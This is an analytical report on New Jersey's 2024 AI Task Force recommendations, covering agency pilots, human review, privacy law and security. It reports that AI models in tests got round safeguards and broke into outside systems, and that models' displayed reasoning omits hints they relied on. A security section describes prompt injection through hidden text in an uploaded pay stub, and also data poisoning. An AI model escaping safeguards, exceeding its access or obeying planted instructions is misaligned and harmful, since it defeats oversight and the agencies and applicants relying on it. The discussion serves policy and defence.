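# New Jersey's 2024 AI Task Force Report: Safeguards for Public Services, Privacy, Security and Equity

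## Who wrote the report and what authority it has

New Jersey's *Report to the Governor on Artificial Intelligence* is a set of policy recommendations that a state task force gave to Governor Phil Murphy on November 12, 2024. It mainly covers generative AI (GenAI), software such as ChatGPT that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. A GenAI model learns patterns from very large collections of existing material and uses them to make something similar. Governments had for years used older "analytical" AI, which finds patterns in data or makes predictions from it without creating new content. The Task Force saw GenAI as different because people with no technical training could now use it by typing plain English.

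Four working groups each wrote one chapter, and together they made 19 recommendations. The safety, security and privacy group made five, about how state agencies should supervise, protect, check and try out AI tools, and how the state should keep its policies current. The workforce group made four, mostly on training and help for people changing jobs. The equity and literacy group made six, largely on education, but it also asked for guidance on discrimination. The innovation group made four, on attracting AI companies, investment and talent.

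### An order to advise

Governor Phil Murphy created the Task Force on October 10, 2023, through *Executive Order No. 346*. He gave seats to nine senior officials or their designees and made three of them co-chairs: the state's chief technology officer, its chief innovation officer and the head of the Economic Development Authority, which works to bring business to New Jersey. The other six included the Attorney General and the director of homeland security. Members were unpaid, and Murphy could add or remove them at will. They had to consult specialists in ethics or AI, people from industry, and professionals from fields such as legal rights, law enforcement and consumer protection. Their report was due within 12 months and came out about a month late.

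The order also made the Task Force "purely advisory in nature". It could demand data and help from any state agency, but it could not tell agencies or private companies how to use AI. The Legislature received the report at the same time as the public and did not have to respond.

In the same order, Murphy required the Office of Information Technology, the state's central technology department, to write a policy "to govern and facilitate use" of AI by executive-branch agencies. Such a policy binds the agencies, whatever the Task Force recommended. Officials already had an acceptable-use policy in place when the report came out, according to Government Technology's *N.J. AI Task Force Report Addresses Workforce, Innovation*, published the following month. That policy is therefore the first place to check what a state employee may do with a chatbot.

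Many of the same officials worked on both tracks. Beth Simone Noveck, the state's chief AI strategist and a co-chair, told Government Technology that the state was already doing, or intended to do, everything the Task Force proposed. There was no formal or legal timeline. Her remark suggests that the report is closer to an administration's account of its own program, with some additions, than to outside advice. That probably made the proposals more likely to be adopted, but it also meant that officials were often judging a program they ran themselves.

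### The people in the room

The Task Force thanked 25 state officials and 36 outside participants. Half of the outsiders worked for companies. Google and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had two people each, and Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had one each. Others came from firms such as Verizon, Pfizer and the payroll company ADP. Thirteen outsiders, including Arvind Narayanan and Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, came from colleges, universities or the council that represents county colleges. The two labor representatives were Charles Wowkanech of the AFL-CIO and Fran Ehret of the Communications Workers of America. Dillon Reisman of the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey was the only participant from a civil liberties group.

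The New Jersey Governor's Office said in *Murphy Administration Releases Report from Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024) that the Task Force had also consulted consumer advocates. None of the 36 affiliations is a consumer organization, though the officials may have spoken to some without listing them.

Several of the companies stood to gain from what the working groups proposed. The safety group advised the state to buy access to existing foundation models (large, already trained models that a buyer can adapt to particular tasks). Microsoft and Google sell such access. The innovation group wanted tax credits and "optimized regulations" to attract data centers, which CoreWeave runs. By March 2025, Microsoft and CoreWeave were also partners in the NJ AI Hub, a research and business center with Princeton, as the New Jersey Governor's Office noted in *New Jersey Named National Leader in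 AI Innovation in New Report* (2025).

None of this proves that the companies shaped the text. Training a foundation model from scratch costs so much that a state would very likely buy one whoever took part. The acknowledgments list only names and employers, not who sat in which working group, who drafted a given passage or who objected to it, so the ACLU's presence is not evidence that it approved of the result either.

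It is unknown how much of the report the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) wrote, or whether it changed any recommendation. The acknowledgments don't mention BCG, but the reference list includes an "Advisory/Strategic engagement with State of NJ" in 2024. One footnote in the workforce chapter links to a folder named "Client deliverables" on BCG's file server, which suggests that the firm handled a draft. The safety group also relied on a BCG survey when it argued against waiting to adopt GenAI. In that survey, 63 percent of New Jersey respondents were comfortable interacting with GenAI in government in some form. BCG advises governments on technology, so it has an interest in governments adopting it.

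### Research by machine

The workforce group used an AI tool, Policy Synth, to help produce its chapter. Policy Synth uses large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to run thousands of web searches and turn the findings into policy ideas. The Citizens Foundation and the Governance Lab developed the open-source tool, and labor economists on the Task Force oversaw its use.

The tool first searched more than 1,000 online sources and listed 20 problem areas. It then produced 1,451 possible solutions to those problems, and another 1,101 for 15 problem areas that workers had ranked highest. The group's members then picked eight priority areas covering both sets and chose the top five ideas in each, which left 40. They combined and cut these to form the group's recommendations.

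In the appendix on Policy Synth, the group wrote that the process had produced five recommendations, but the chapter and the executive summary each list four. When introducing the recommendations in the chapter, the group promised measures ranging from training and apprenticeships to "bias audits", which check whether an AI system produces discriminatory results. None of the four recommendations includes such an audit. Perhaps a fifth recommendation, on auditing, was cut late in the editing, but that is a guess.

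To learn what workers feared or hoped for, the group ran an online exercise for three weeks in August 2024. About 2,200 people made nearly 68,000 choices between pairs of statements about the biggest effect GenAI would have on work in New Jersey. Of the 96 statements, 59 described problems and 37 described opportunities. Almost all of the top 50 statements were negative, compared with about 31 if workers had chosen at random. Those who took part were plainly worried, but they were not a representative sample, so the result is weak evidence about New Jersey workers in general.

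Their top-ranked statement was that privacy laws would struggle to keep up with AI surveillance. The group included privacy and surveillance among its eight priority areas, but its four printed recommendations cover AI skills, a careers website, support for job changers and help for small businesses. None would limit how an employer monitors staff. In the governor's press release, Noveck contrasted the Task Force's direct engagement with workers with a "top-down process". That engagement is more evident in the group's list of problems than in its choice of remedies. The appendix gives no criteria for the cuts from 2,552 ideas to 40 and from 40 to the final few, so an outsider cannot tell why the surveillance ideas were dropped.

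### The questions left open

The Task Force chose not to answer some policy questions. It wrote that the federal government might be better placed to settle some of these, with states filling the gaps, and that others were too new or changing too fast. The safety group described laws in other states, including Colorado's on high-risk AI systems and Utah's on consumer protection, and summarized the arguments on both sides without endorsing either law. It gave only general criteria for new rules, saying they should fit the problem, be effective against abuse, and adapt quickly as the technology changes.

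That restraint was reasonable in 2024, as long as someone returned to the questions later. The Task Force recognized this and called in its introduction for a committee that would meet regularly to discuss new issues and consider state action. The safety group's fifth recommendation gave the same task to the Task Force itself, which was to keep meeting, watch other governments and judge whether existing law was enough.

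The Task Force disbanded within weeks. Government Technology reported in December 2024 that its work had officially concluded, though the governor could re-create it or set up a similar body. Noveck saw no need for a formal extension, since the members were state leaders who often talked about AI anyway. Such informal talks may well be enough to coordinate state projects, but the Task Force had recommended a more durable arrangement. Informal talks don't guarantee a place for the unions, the ACLU or the university researchers, and they don't require anyone to publish findings.

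### A quiet reception

Most of the early praise came from people who had commissioned the report or worked on it. Murphy thanked the Task Force and said he looked forward to carrying out its recommendations "in the coming months". All three co-chairs also expressed approval in the press release. The next day, Fazelpoor (2024) covered the news for a business publication in *NJ AI Task Force releases recommendations*, quoting only Murphy, Noveck and her fellow co-chair Tim Sullivan. Government Technology quoted only two co-chairs.

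In July 2025, Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, rated New Jersey one of only three states with "Advanced" readiness for AI, based on leadership and governance, staff capacity, and technical infrastructure. The New Jersey Governor's Office publicized the rating and noted that Code for America had highlighted the Task Force. This is better evidence than a co-chair's praise, but the rating covered the whole state program, including employee training and the NJ AI Assistant, the state's own chatbot for its staff. Code for America did not assess whether the 19 recommendations were sound or complete.

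No detailed independent review of the whole report seems to have appeared, favorable or hostile. The lack of criticism should not count as agreement, because the report is advisory and has no deadline or legal effect, so opponents have little to fight.

### After Murphy

In his last year in office, Murphy went ahead with much of the program, including the AI Hub and a grant competition for AI software. The assumption that the federal government would settle some of the harder questions became doubtful in December 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. In his *Statement by Governor Murphy on the Trump Administration's Executive Order*, Murphy objected that the order violated states' rights and would hamper New Jersey's efforts.

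Mikie Sherrill succeeded him in January 2026. She has not re-created the Task Force by executive order. The State of New Jersey's list of her first 28 orders includes no such body, and the closest is an office for young people's mental health online. Order 28 set up an economic development council. Newsroom America's *Sherrill Signs Executive Order Launching 'New Jersey Means Business' Economic Strategy* (2026) mentions a state supercomputer initiative among its plans, but the council's purpose is economic growth. Her next two orders, in late November, dealt with state contracting and student literacy. A governor can also take advice on AI without signing an order.

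The open questions are now before the Legislature, where one of the Task Force's participants is pressing for binding rules. In September 2026 Wowkanech, as president of the state AFL-CIO, launched a campaign for the FAIR Act, a bill that would broadly protect workers as employers adopt AI. He evidently did not consider the 2024 recommendations sufficient. Pizarro (2026), in *Trenton Tackles AI in the Workplace as AFL-CIO Launches FAIR Act Campaign*, reported that the bill's main sponsors were Senator Andrew Zwicker and Assemblywoman Heather Simmons.

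On October 19, 2026, an Assembly committee discussed three bills by Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy that go well beyond anything the Task Force proposed for AI companies:

- A5089 would require labels on AI-generated content showing the model, the date and the company behind it. The fine would be $5,000 per violation, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Gov. Sherrill Signs Executive Order in Response to Crop Losses* (2026), a roundup of state policy news.
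- A5090 would let the state fine companies whose generative AI platforms do certain kinds of harm, such as exploiting children. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, put the penalty at $20,000 per violation.
- A5275 would make certain AI developers disclose information to the Attorney General. LegiScan's *NJ A5275* (2026) lists an identical bill in the Senate.

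Seewald (2026), in *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models*, described the hearing. Macurdy argued that AI could bring "catastrophic threats" as well as large benefits, and that companies would strengthen their safeguards if they faced civil liability. He cited recent security tests that had gone wrong. In July OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test got around their safeguards, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Anthropic then reported three cases in which its Claude models entered real systems without authorization, and blamed a misconfigured test environment. The Task Force had warned of people attacking AI systems and of criminals using AI. It had also noted that models may have unexpected capabilities, but its examples did not include a model breaking into outside computers during a test.

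Jack Ramirez of the New Jersey Business and Industry Association replied that the bills would hurt small developers and that companies might keep some products out of the state. He was most worried about the disclosure bill because AI products cross state lines, and he wanted one federal framework instead of a "patchwork". His argument about small developers is strongest if the duties fall on small firms as well as the largest laboratories. His preference for federal rules is close to the Task Force's own reason for holding back in 2024, but relying on a federal framework offers little protection while none exists. The committee did not vote on the three bills.

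A fourth bill, A5607, moved faster. It would treat chatbots as consumer products, so a provider could be liable for harm to a user even after taking all reasonable care. It follows a model bill that the privacy group EPIC wrote with two other advocacy organizations. An Assembly committee approved it on the day of Macurdy's hearing, as Pizarro (2026) reported in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*. By mid-November, according to Giella, it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

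## How state agencies should test, check and supervise generative AI

The safety group wanted agencies to adopt GenAI soon, through small trials, with people checking the results. It argued that employees were probably already using such tools without clear controls, and that the state would find it harder to catch up later. The possible uses it listed ranged from drafting regulations to helping call centers, and included checking applications for public benefits such as heating assistance. GenAI would scan an application for missing items, flag errors, make a preliminary check against the eligibility rules and write a report for the employee reviewing the case.

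The group did not describe such a tool in operation, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a woman applies for help with her heating bill and uploads two pay stubs, one of them from a job she has since lost. The tool counts both wages, which puts her over the income limit, and marks her "likely ineligible" even though she qualifies.

### Choosing and running a pilot

The group advised agencies to ask first whether GenAI was the best and safest choice, because older analytical AI could handle many of the uses on its list. For heating aid, a language model is good at reading a photographed pay stub, but comparing an income with a fixed limit takes a line of ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time. A sensible agency would let the model extract the figures and leave the comparison to ordinary software. That would not correct the woman's income by itself, but an employee could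 see two employers listed and ask about them.

A project then has to meet seven criteria before it becomes a pilot.

| Criterion | What the heating office would have to show |
|---|---|
| Strong business case | Slow decisions are a real problem, and fixing them is worth the cost of building and running the tool |
| Alignment with strategic goals | The tool fits the agency's short-term and long-term plans |
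| Organizational buy-in | Leaders, program staff and technical staff support the trial |
| Feasibility | The agency can build the tool at reasonable speed and cost with its current abilities |
| Resource availability | Employees have time to prepare the data and oversee the project |
| Best-fit technology | No other method, such as a clearer form, would work as well for the same money or less |
| Ethical and legal compliance | The agency can keep the risk of wrongful denials within reason |

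The group did not weight the criteria or set passing scores. Its formal recommendation also omits best-fit technology, the criterion most likely to stop an agency from using GenAI for its own sake.

The pilot follows a "test-and-learn" approach. A few users try the simplest workable version, and the agency gathers data, then adds users and functions if the results are good. The heating office could run the tool on old applications that experienced staff have already decided, so that no mistake leaves anyone without heat. The error in the woman's case would show up if the old files included people who had recently lost a job.

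Small trials can easily miss uncommon errors. If the tool wrongly marks 2 percent of eligible applicants as ineligible, a trial with 50 eligible applicants has about a 36 percent chance of containing no such case. With 300, the chance is well under 1 percent. An agency therefore has to decide what error rate it could accept before it sets the size of a trial. The group gave no figure for the error rate or the trial size.

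Five criteria then guide the decision to stop, continue or expand: beneficial outcomes, cost-effectiveness, lessons learned, user satisfaction, and whether the tool has raised legal or ethical concerns. The heating tool's users are employees, who may like it, and it may also reduce processing times and costs. The pilot could therefore do well on the first four criteria even if the woman is turned away. The fifth helps her only if somebody notices a problem and raises it. The group's formal recommendation mentions outcomes, cost, learning and user feedback, but omits the fifth criterion. This was probably a drafting oversight, but an agency that read only the recommendation could expand a tool without any ethical review.

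The group wanted agencies to keep monitoring a tool's inputs and outputs after expanding its use. For heating aid, the most useful check would be to have an employee review a random sample of rejected and returned applications from scratch. Complaints are a poor substitute, because someone who wrongly believes she doesn't qualify may never appeal.

### What a human reviewer can catch

The first recommendation was to keep a human in the loop. Employees should review AI output, make or review "critical decisions", and step in to prevent or correct errors. "Make or review" could mean that an employee decides the case using the tool's notes, or only that the employee approves a decision the tool has made. The group did not say which decisions count as critical. It also described human review as a common safeguard for "early-stage" GenAI, so it is unclear whether the review would continue once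 a tool is established.

A reviewer who opens both pay stubs will probably notice that one is old and call the applicant, but a reviewer with 80 files to clear may read only the label "likely ineligible". Much of the promised saving comes from reading less, so reviewers are under pressure to rely on the label. The group added to that pressure by listing "unnecessary layers of review for GenAI outputs" among the possible barriers to adoption.

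The mistake can also happen before any reviewer is involved. In Route Fifty's *How New Jersey’s AI assistant saves the state time and money* (2025), Dave Cole, then the state's chief innovation officer and a Task Force member, described plans for checking grant documents in bulk. An applicant who uploaded the wrong document could find out immediately instead of weeks later. Cole wanted a human in the loop throughout the review, and instant feedback would help most people. But if the software wrongly tells the woman that her pay stub is invalid, she may give up before she submits anything, and the agency would have no file to review or denial to count.

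The equity group named the underlying problem, automation bias, when it warned that recruiters may trust hiring software's recommendations too much to check them. Neither group proposed a specific protection for reviewers. Training on the limits of AI may help, but the research suggests that agencies should not assume human oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies require. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid blame for bad tools. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence for public review.

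Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found less bleak results in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show that pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made them more cautious. A short experiment can't show how months of mostly correct advice affect a reviewer's attention, so Green's demand for evidence from the workplace still seems right.

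The heating office could gather some of that evidence cheaply. Reviewers could decide a sample of cases before seeing the tool's recommendation. Supervisors could add files with known errors to the reviewers' work and count how many they catch. The office could also use the tool to speed up approvals but have an employee read every likely denial in full, because a wrong denial may leave a household without heat, which is worse than a wrong approval that costs the state some money.

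### Checking a model that someone else built

Under the quality assurance recommendation, agencies should test the tool for accuracy and bias, monitor its performance, disclose how the model works and how its maker trained it, and have it cite sources for its answers. One of the main dangers is hallucination, when a model presents false or nonsensical output as fact. In the heating office, for example, the model could report a wage that appears on neither pay stub. To address this, the group suggested writing better prompts, validating the output, and chaining models together, for instance so that one checks another.

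Citations are the most practical of these measures. If the tool links each figure to its source document, an employee can check it in seconds. Cole told Route Fifty that his office similarly advises employees who summarize public feedback to ask the chatbot for exact quotes and look them up in the original. This catches invented facts but does little to catch real ones that the tool misjudges. For example, the tool would cite the woman's old pay stub correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

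It is much harder for the state to disclose how a model was trained when it buys its models, as the group advised, because the makers often keep such details secret. New Jersey's chatbot was running on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2025, according to Cole. OpenAI had declined to describe GPT-4's training data or training method in its 2023 technical report. The state could still post a general note about how such models work, which the group also suggested. A heating office would learn more from testing the model on New Jersey cases, and retesting it whenever the supplier changes it, than from a list of training data.

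The recommendations on oversight, quality assurance and pilots have no deadlines or budgets, and the group did not name an office to confirm that agencies follow them. Rereading rejected applications takes paid staff time, and an agency under pressure to show savings will be tempted to cut that time first.

### What the performance figures measure

The Task Force reported that rewriting emails in plain language with the NJ AI Assistant had raised residents' response rates by 35 percent. Four months earlier, State of New Jersey's *Governor Murphy Unveils AI Tool For State Employees and Training Course* (2024) had reported that residents were responding "35% faster", which does not necessarily mean that more of them responded. The Task Force probably misstated the result. It may also have credited the wrong tool, since the state announced the result on the day it launched the Assistant, and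 Cole recalled that his team had begun this kind of work with ChatGPT. Neither document gives a sample size or a comparison group. The team was also redesigning the messages by other methods, so the AI's share of the improvement is unclear.

In the same announcement, the State of New Jersey credited AI with a 50 percent increase in successfully resolved calls at the call center for ANCHOR, a property tax relief program. The AI analyzed earlier calls, rather than answering new ones, to suggest better self-service menus so that callers could find what they needed without waiting for an agent. This use is sensible and low-risk, and people can reject a bad suggestion. But the state did not give the number of resolved calls before the change or define a resolved call, which matters because a caller who gives up on a menu may be hard to distinguish from one who found the answer.

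The Task Force's estimate that public-facing chatbots could cut requests for staff help by 30 to 50 percent came from a 2023 article on customer service by the consultancy BCG, not from results in New Jersey. The Task Force cited it in discussing AskNJEMS, a pilot at the environmental department that was still in development and meant for employees first. A drop in requests would also be ambiguous, because people stop asking when they lose patience as well as when they get an answer.

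BCG's finding that 63 percent of residents are comfortable with GenAI in government has limits too. The survey series behind it, which BCG produced with the software company Salesforce, covered more than 41,600 people in 48 jurisdictions (Carrasco, Mailes and Browne, 2024, *2024 Global Report*), but the Task Force did not give the size of the New Jersey sample. The figure also covers comfort with GenAI in any form, so it could include people who would ask a chatbot for office hours but object to a machine screening their heating applications.

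These figures are good enough to justify more trials, but they say almost nothing about how often the tools make mistakes.

### The state's chatbot and the people using it

The NJ AI Assistant, launched in July 2024, is the state's largest test of GenAI by number of users. Employees use it to draft text, summarize documents and sort public comments. The state built the website and chat interface itself and paid for access to OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud service. Cole put the cost at about $1 per user per month, compared with $20 or more for a commercial license. With 14,000 monthly users, he estimated that the state could be saving more than $3 million a year. That estimate assumes the state would otherwise have bought a license for every user, and it leaves out any time that employees saved or lost.

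Use of the tool has grown steadily. More than 8,000 people had tried it by November 2024, and about a fifth of the state workforce were active users by August 2025. In 2026 its developers announced version 2.0 and reported 300,000 sessions and 1 million prompts, according to StateScoop's *New Jersey releases upgraded AI assistant for state employees*. They rebuilt the tool after surveying hundreds of users and interviewing some in depth. The new version has a "thoughts" section that displays the model's reasoning so employees can spot errors and possible bias.

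The reasoning a model displays is useful, but it can mislead. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that models often used a hint to reach an answer without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A tidy explanation might even make a reviewer in the heating office more trusting, though the pay stubs are better evidence.

The best published results for the Assistant come from specific tasks. NJDOL, the state labor department, won a 2025 award from the nonprofit US Digital Response for using it to simplify unemployment and family leave material in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole. The department built glossaries and prompts that other governments can copy. However, the award does not show how often the Assistant makes errors, and the state does not seem to have published an error rate for it.

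Pennsylvania came closer to the controlled pilot that the Task Force recommended. Over a year, 175 employees from 14 agencies tried ChatGPT while researchers from Carnegie Mellon University advised the state, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible Ethical Use*. The state held feedback sessions every two weeks and interviewed users. Participants estimated that they saved an average of 95 minutes a day on administrative tasks, though people are not very good at estimating time saved. Still, the defined group and fixed period make the result easier to judge than a running total of prompts.

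Before the launch, in May and June 2024, New Jersey emailed a survey to about 64,000 public workers and received 5,158 replies, a response rate of roughly 8 percent. Of those who answered, about 88 percent knew little or nothing about GenAI, and 79 percent had never used it at work. The NJ AI Task Force's *Your Future of AI* (2024) acknowledges that the results don't represent the whole workforce, since people chose whether to take part. The headline finding of optimism is even weaker. Two-thirds agreed that GenAI's effects would be "mostly positive", but the only other option was "mostly negative". On an earlier question, 37 percent did not know whether GenAI would make their own work easier or harder.

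Of the respondents who rarely or never used GenAI at work, 22 percent said the main reason was that they didn't know whether they were allowed to. This answer was less prominent but matters more for supervision. Murphy had announced a policy on the subject about six months earlier, but it had clearly not reached everyone, and some of those who did use AI may have been equally unsure of the rules.

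The state has since added a notice that appears when employees log in to the Assistant, and version 2.0 links to the acceptable-use policy from inside the tool. In 2025 that policy included about a dozen encouraged uses, which Cole's office was moving to a website so it could update them more often. The general training course, which the state developed with the nonprofit InnovateUS, covers drafting, summarizing, brainstorming and risks such as bias. The course is voluntary, but the Task Force described a training video as mandatory for users of the Assistant.

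Researchers including Gregory Porumbescu of Rutgers, who had also contributed to the Task Force, published a broader report on InnovateUS training in October 2026. McCue (2026) summarizes their findings in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report*. The program has trained more than 250,000 public professionals nationwide. Nearly two-thirds of participants had no workplace experience with GenAI, and those less familiar with it knew of few uses beyond writing reports and summarizing files. These findings support the case for basic training, but they don't show whether trained employees catch more errors, which is what the heating applicant needs them to do.

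### Police reports

The safety group's examples included an AI-powered bank of legal briefs for public defenders but nothing for police. But police use of AI has spread. *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (News From The States, 2026) reports that officers in towns from Mount Holly to Eastampton rely on AI to draft incident reports. AI-powered cameras track pedestrians and drivers in Trenton, and police in Cape May County used AI to look for clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy. The governor's order on AI policy covers executive-branch agencies, so it does not apply to local police departments.

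Two bills would begin to fill that gap, according to *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026). A-759 would have the Attorney General study the accuracy of facial recognition and how police use it, then recommend a statewide policy. A-3076 calls for a similar study and recommendation on AI, along with a policy requiring officers to review AI-written reports for accuracy and completeness. An Assembly committee held a hearing on both bills in October 2026.

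An officer who was at the scene is better placed to spot an invented detail than a clerk who has never met the applicant. But the officer also has an interest in how the report reads, and a fluent draft may influence what he remembers. Prosecutors and courts rely on these documents, so an error can affect a defendant for months. A stronger rule would also make departments keep the AI's first draft, so that a defense lawyer could see what the officer changed.

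### From chatbots to agents

The Task Force wrote its safeguards mainly for tools that produce output for a person to read. An AI agent carries out a series of actions in other software, often without waiting for approval between steps. An agent handling heating assistance applications might look up an applicant's wages in a state database, decide that a document is missing, email a request for it and close the file if the applicant doesn't answer in time.

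Some of the Task Force's advice also applies well to AI agents. A state agency should still ask whether a simpler tool would do, run a trial first, and stop the trial if the results are bad. Limits on which records a tool can open matter even more for an AI agent.

Output review works poorly for AI agents, because by the time an employee reads the agent's summary, the agent has already sent the email and may have closed the file. An employee has to check the agent's work before it does anything that is hard to undo, such as denying an application or missing a deadline, and the agency needs a complete log of the agent's actions and a way to reverse them. Limiting a pilot to a few users also gives much less protection than it does with a chatbot, since one employee with an agent could close a thousand applications overnight. The agency should therefore cap the number and kind of actions as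 well as the number of users.

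## Privacy, cybersecurity, deepfakes and misinformation

The safety group's second recommendation was to build privacy and security into the state's rules for AI. Its long, general list of measures covers data policies, technology to detect attacks, testing, staff training and a plan for handling incidents. These measures would protect records such as the heating applicant's pay stubs, which an AI tool needs to check her form and which show her name, employer and wages.

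### Where her record could leak

A clerk can put private data at risk by pasting pay stubs into a personal chatbot account because it is quicker. The Task Force called staff use of outside tools without approval or supervision "shadow AI". It wanted the state to train employees and keep its data out of external models. The NJ AI Assistant gives employees an approved alternative, and the state does not let the assistant's supplier train models on what they type. Security software can also flag a Social Security number as it leaves a state computer. These measures do little to stop a clerk from photographing a pay stub with her own phone.

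Inside the agency, the group wanted two established security practices. Least-privilege access lets each person or program open only the records their work requires. Zero-trust architecture verifies every user and request, including those inside the network. If a criminal stole a clerk's password, the system might refuse a login from an unfamiliar laptop, and a successful login would open only that clerk's cases. An AI tool needs the same limits, since checking a pay stub doesn't require access to medical records. These are the most concrete protections in the chapter, though they can't stop a clerk from misusing files she is allowed to see.

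The record may then go to the company that runs the model. The task force advised agencies to send vendors only the data a task requires, in a form that makes people hard to identify. The heating tool needs wages and pay dates but not the applicant's name, so the agency can remove the name before sending the record.

The group also wanted a "locally protected model" that would keep residents' private data away from outside services. That is hard to reconcile with its advice to buy access to existing foundation models. The model behind the NJ AI Assistant, for example, runs in Microsoft's cloud. A contract can limit what Microsoft does with the data, but the data still leaves the state's own systems. The state could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. But it would then have to secure and update those machines itself, and if it did this badly, it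 could be worse off than with a good contract.

### Attacks on the model itself

The group was vaguer about attacks on AI models. One such attack is model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct its training data. This would put the heating applicant at risk only if the state trained a model on her file. That could happen, because the group also advised the state to prepare high-quality data for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular job.

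The group wrote that the state should mitigate this risk but did not say how. The simplest way is to leave personal files out of the training data and let the tool look up a case when an employee asks about it, so that the usual access limits still apply. If an agency has to train on case files, its engineers can use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record affects the model much. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

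Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that a model gives wrong results. The group's example was a fraud detector that lets fraud through. An insider at the heating office could add false approvals for a made-up employer to the training data, and the tool might learn to trust that employer's pay stubs. The group also warned of model theft, in which someone copies an agency's predictive model and could exploit the data and insights in it. Someone who stole a fraud detector could test false claims on it until one got through.

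Access limits make theft harder. The group offered only general measures against poisoning, such as testing, regular reviews and cross-agency approval of AI projects. An agency could also log every change to the training data and test each new version of the model on a fixed set of cases that very few people can edit.

A dishonest applicant could attack the tool with much less effort by uploading a pay stub that contains an instruction to mark him eligible, hidden as white text on a white background. This is called prompt injection, and it can work because a language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text. The group left it out of its discussion of cyberattacks, although any agency that accepts uploads needs a defense against it. Software can remove hidden text, but it's safer not to let the model approve anything.

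The group wanted clear leadership roles and "escalation paths", or set routes for passing a problem to more senior staff, for when something goes wrong. It did not say who should fill the roles or where the routes should lead. The heating office, for example, would need to know who may switch the tool off on a Friday night without asking permission.

### A privacy law that exempts the state

The Task Force told state agencies to ensure "continuous compliance" with the New Jersey Data Privacy Act (NJDPA), the state's consumer privacy law, but Section 10 of the Act exempts all state agencies, as well as local governments and their offices, according to the enacted text in the NJ State Law Library's *Legislative History Checklist*. Governor Murphy had signed the Act ten months before the Task Force published its advice.

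The mistake matters because two of the Act's protections would suit the heating office well. One is the risk assessment a company must complete before it handles personal data in a way that presents a "heightened risk of harm". This includes selling the data, using sensitive data such as health or immigration status, and some profiling. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates or predicts a person's economic situation, health or behavior, among other things. A company must assess profiling if it can foresee, for instance, unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact or financial injury. In the assessment, the company must weigh the benefits against the risks that remain after its safeguards. The state's Division of Consumer Affairs can demand the assessment, but the public cannot see it.

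The other protection is a right to opt out of profiling that contributes to important decisions about matters such as housing, health care or access to essential goods and services. A renter could refuse to let a large rental platform profile her for such a decision. The heating applicant has no right to opt out of profiling by the state, even if a wrong decision leaves her without heat.

The group also wrote that the Act would apply when a contractor profiles people with data from the state, but that is doubtful in the ordinary case. The Act penalizes violations by the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and calls a company that follows a client's instructions a "processor". Here the contractor would be the processor, and the controller would be a state agency, which is exempt. A contractor that began using heating files for its own purposes, such as improving a product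 it sells elsewhere, would become a controller itself. The Act could then apply to the contractor if it handled data on at least 100,000 consumers a year, or 25,000 if it also profited from selling personal data. The Act does not directly address processors that work for exempt agencies, so a court might read it differently.

This leaves the contract to do most of the work. The group advised agencies to require NJDPA compliance in their vendor agreements, but a vendor with no duties under the Act could comply by doing nothing. An agency would do better to copy out the terms that the Act prescribes for processors:

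- written instructions on what the vendor may do with the data, and for how long
- a duty of confidentiality for everyone who handles it
- the same obligations for subcontractors
- deletion or return of the data when the work ends
- inspections, or a yearly independent assessment at the vendor's expense

It should also forbid the vendor to train its own models on the files.

Other laws do bind agencies. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers state health plans such as Medicaid, and FERPA protects student records. New Jersey's breach law requires public bodies and businesses to notify people whose personal information has been exposed. Under a 2023 state law, agencies and government contractors must report cybersecurity incidents to the state's homeland security office within 72 hours. Executive-branch agencies must also follow the state's AI policy. But these rules mostly cover particular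 kinds of records or apply after a breach, and they don't give the heating applicant a general right to refuse automated screening.

Even businesses lack detailed rules under the NJDPA. The Division of Consumer Affairs proposed some in June 2025 but let them lapse a year later, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New Jersey's Proposed Data Privacy Regulations Have Expired* (2026). The proposal drew about 50 comments. Companies' objections included vague notice requirements and a limit on using personal data to train AI. The privacy group EPIC and four allies argued in *New Jersey Comments on Proposed Rulemaking* that the Act itself protects residents too little. The Division would have to publish a new proposal and take comments again before adopting any rules.

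The Act remains enforceable in the meantime. Violations carry penalties of up to $10,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Business Groups Ask New Jersey To Narrow Data Broker Definition* (2025). Only the Attorney General's office can enforce the Act, so residents cannot sue under it.

On June 30, 2026, Governor Sherrill signed an amendment that bans the sale of sensitive data, even with the person's consent. Faegre Drinker's *New Jersey Enacts Sweeping Data Broker and Data Collector Registration Law* (2026) explains that the ban covers companies too small to fall under the rest of the NJDPA and that data brokers face a penalty of $50,000 per record. The ban took effect immediately, but in July an unnamed senior official said the administration would wait for the Legislature to fix defects in the law. Two days later, the Attorney General's office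 signaled a different approach, according to Wildstein's *Confusion persists over enforcement of N.J. data privacy law* (2026). A ban on selling data would not stop an agency from running the same data through an AI tool.

### What workers feared most

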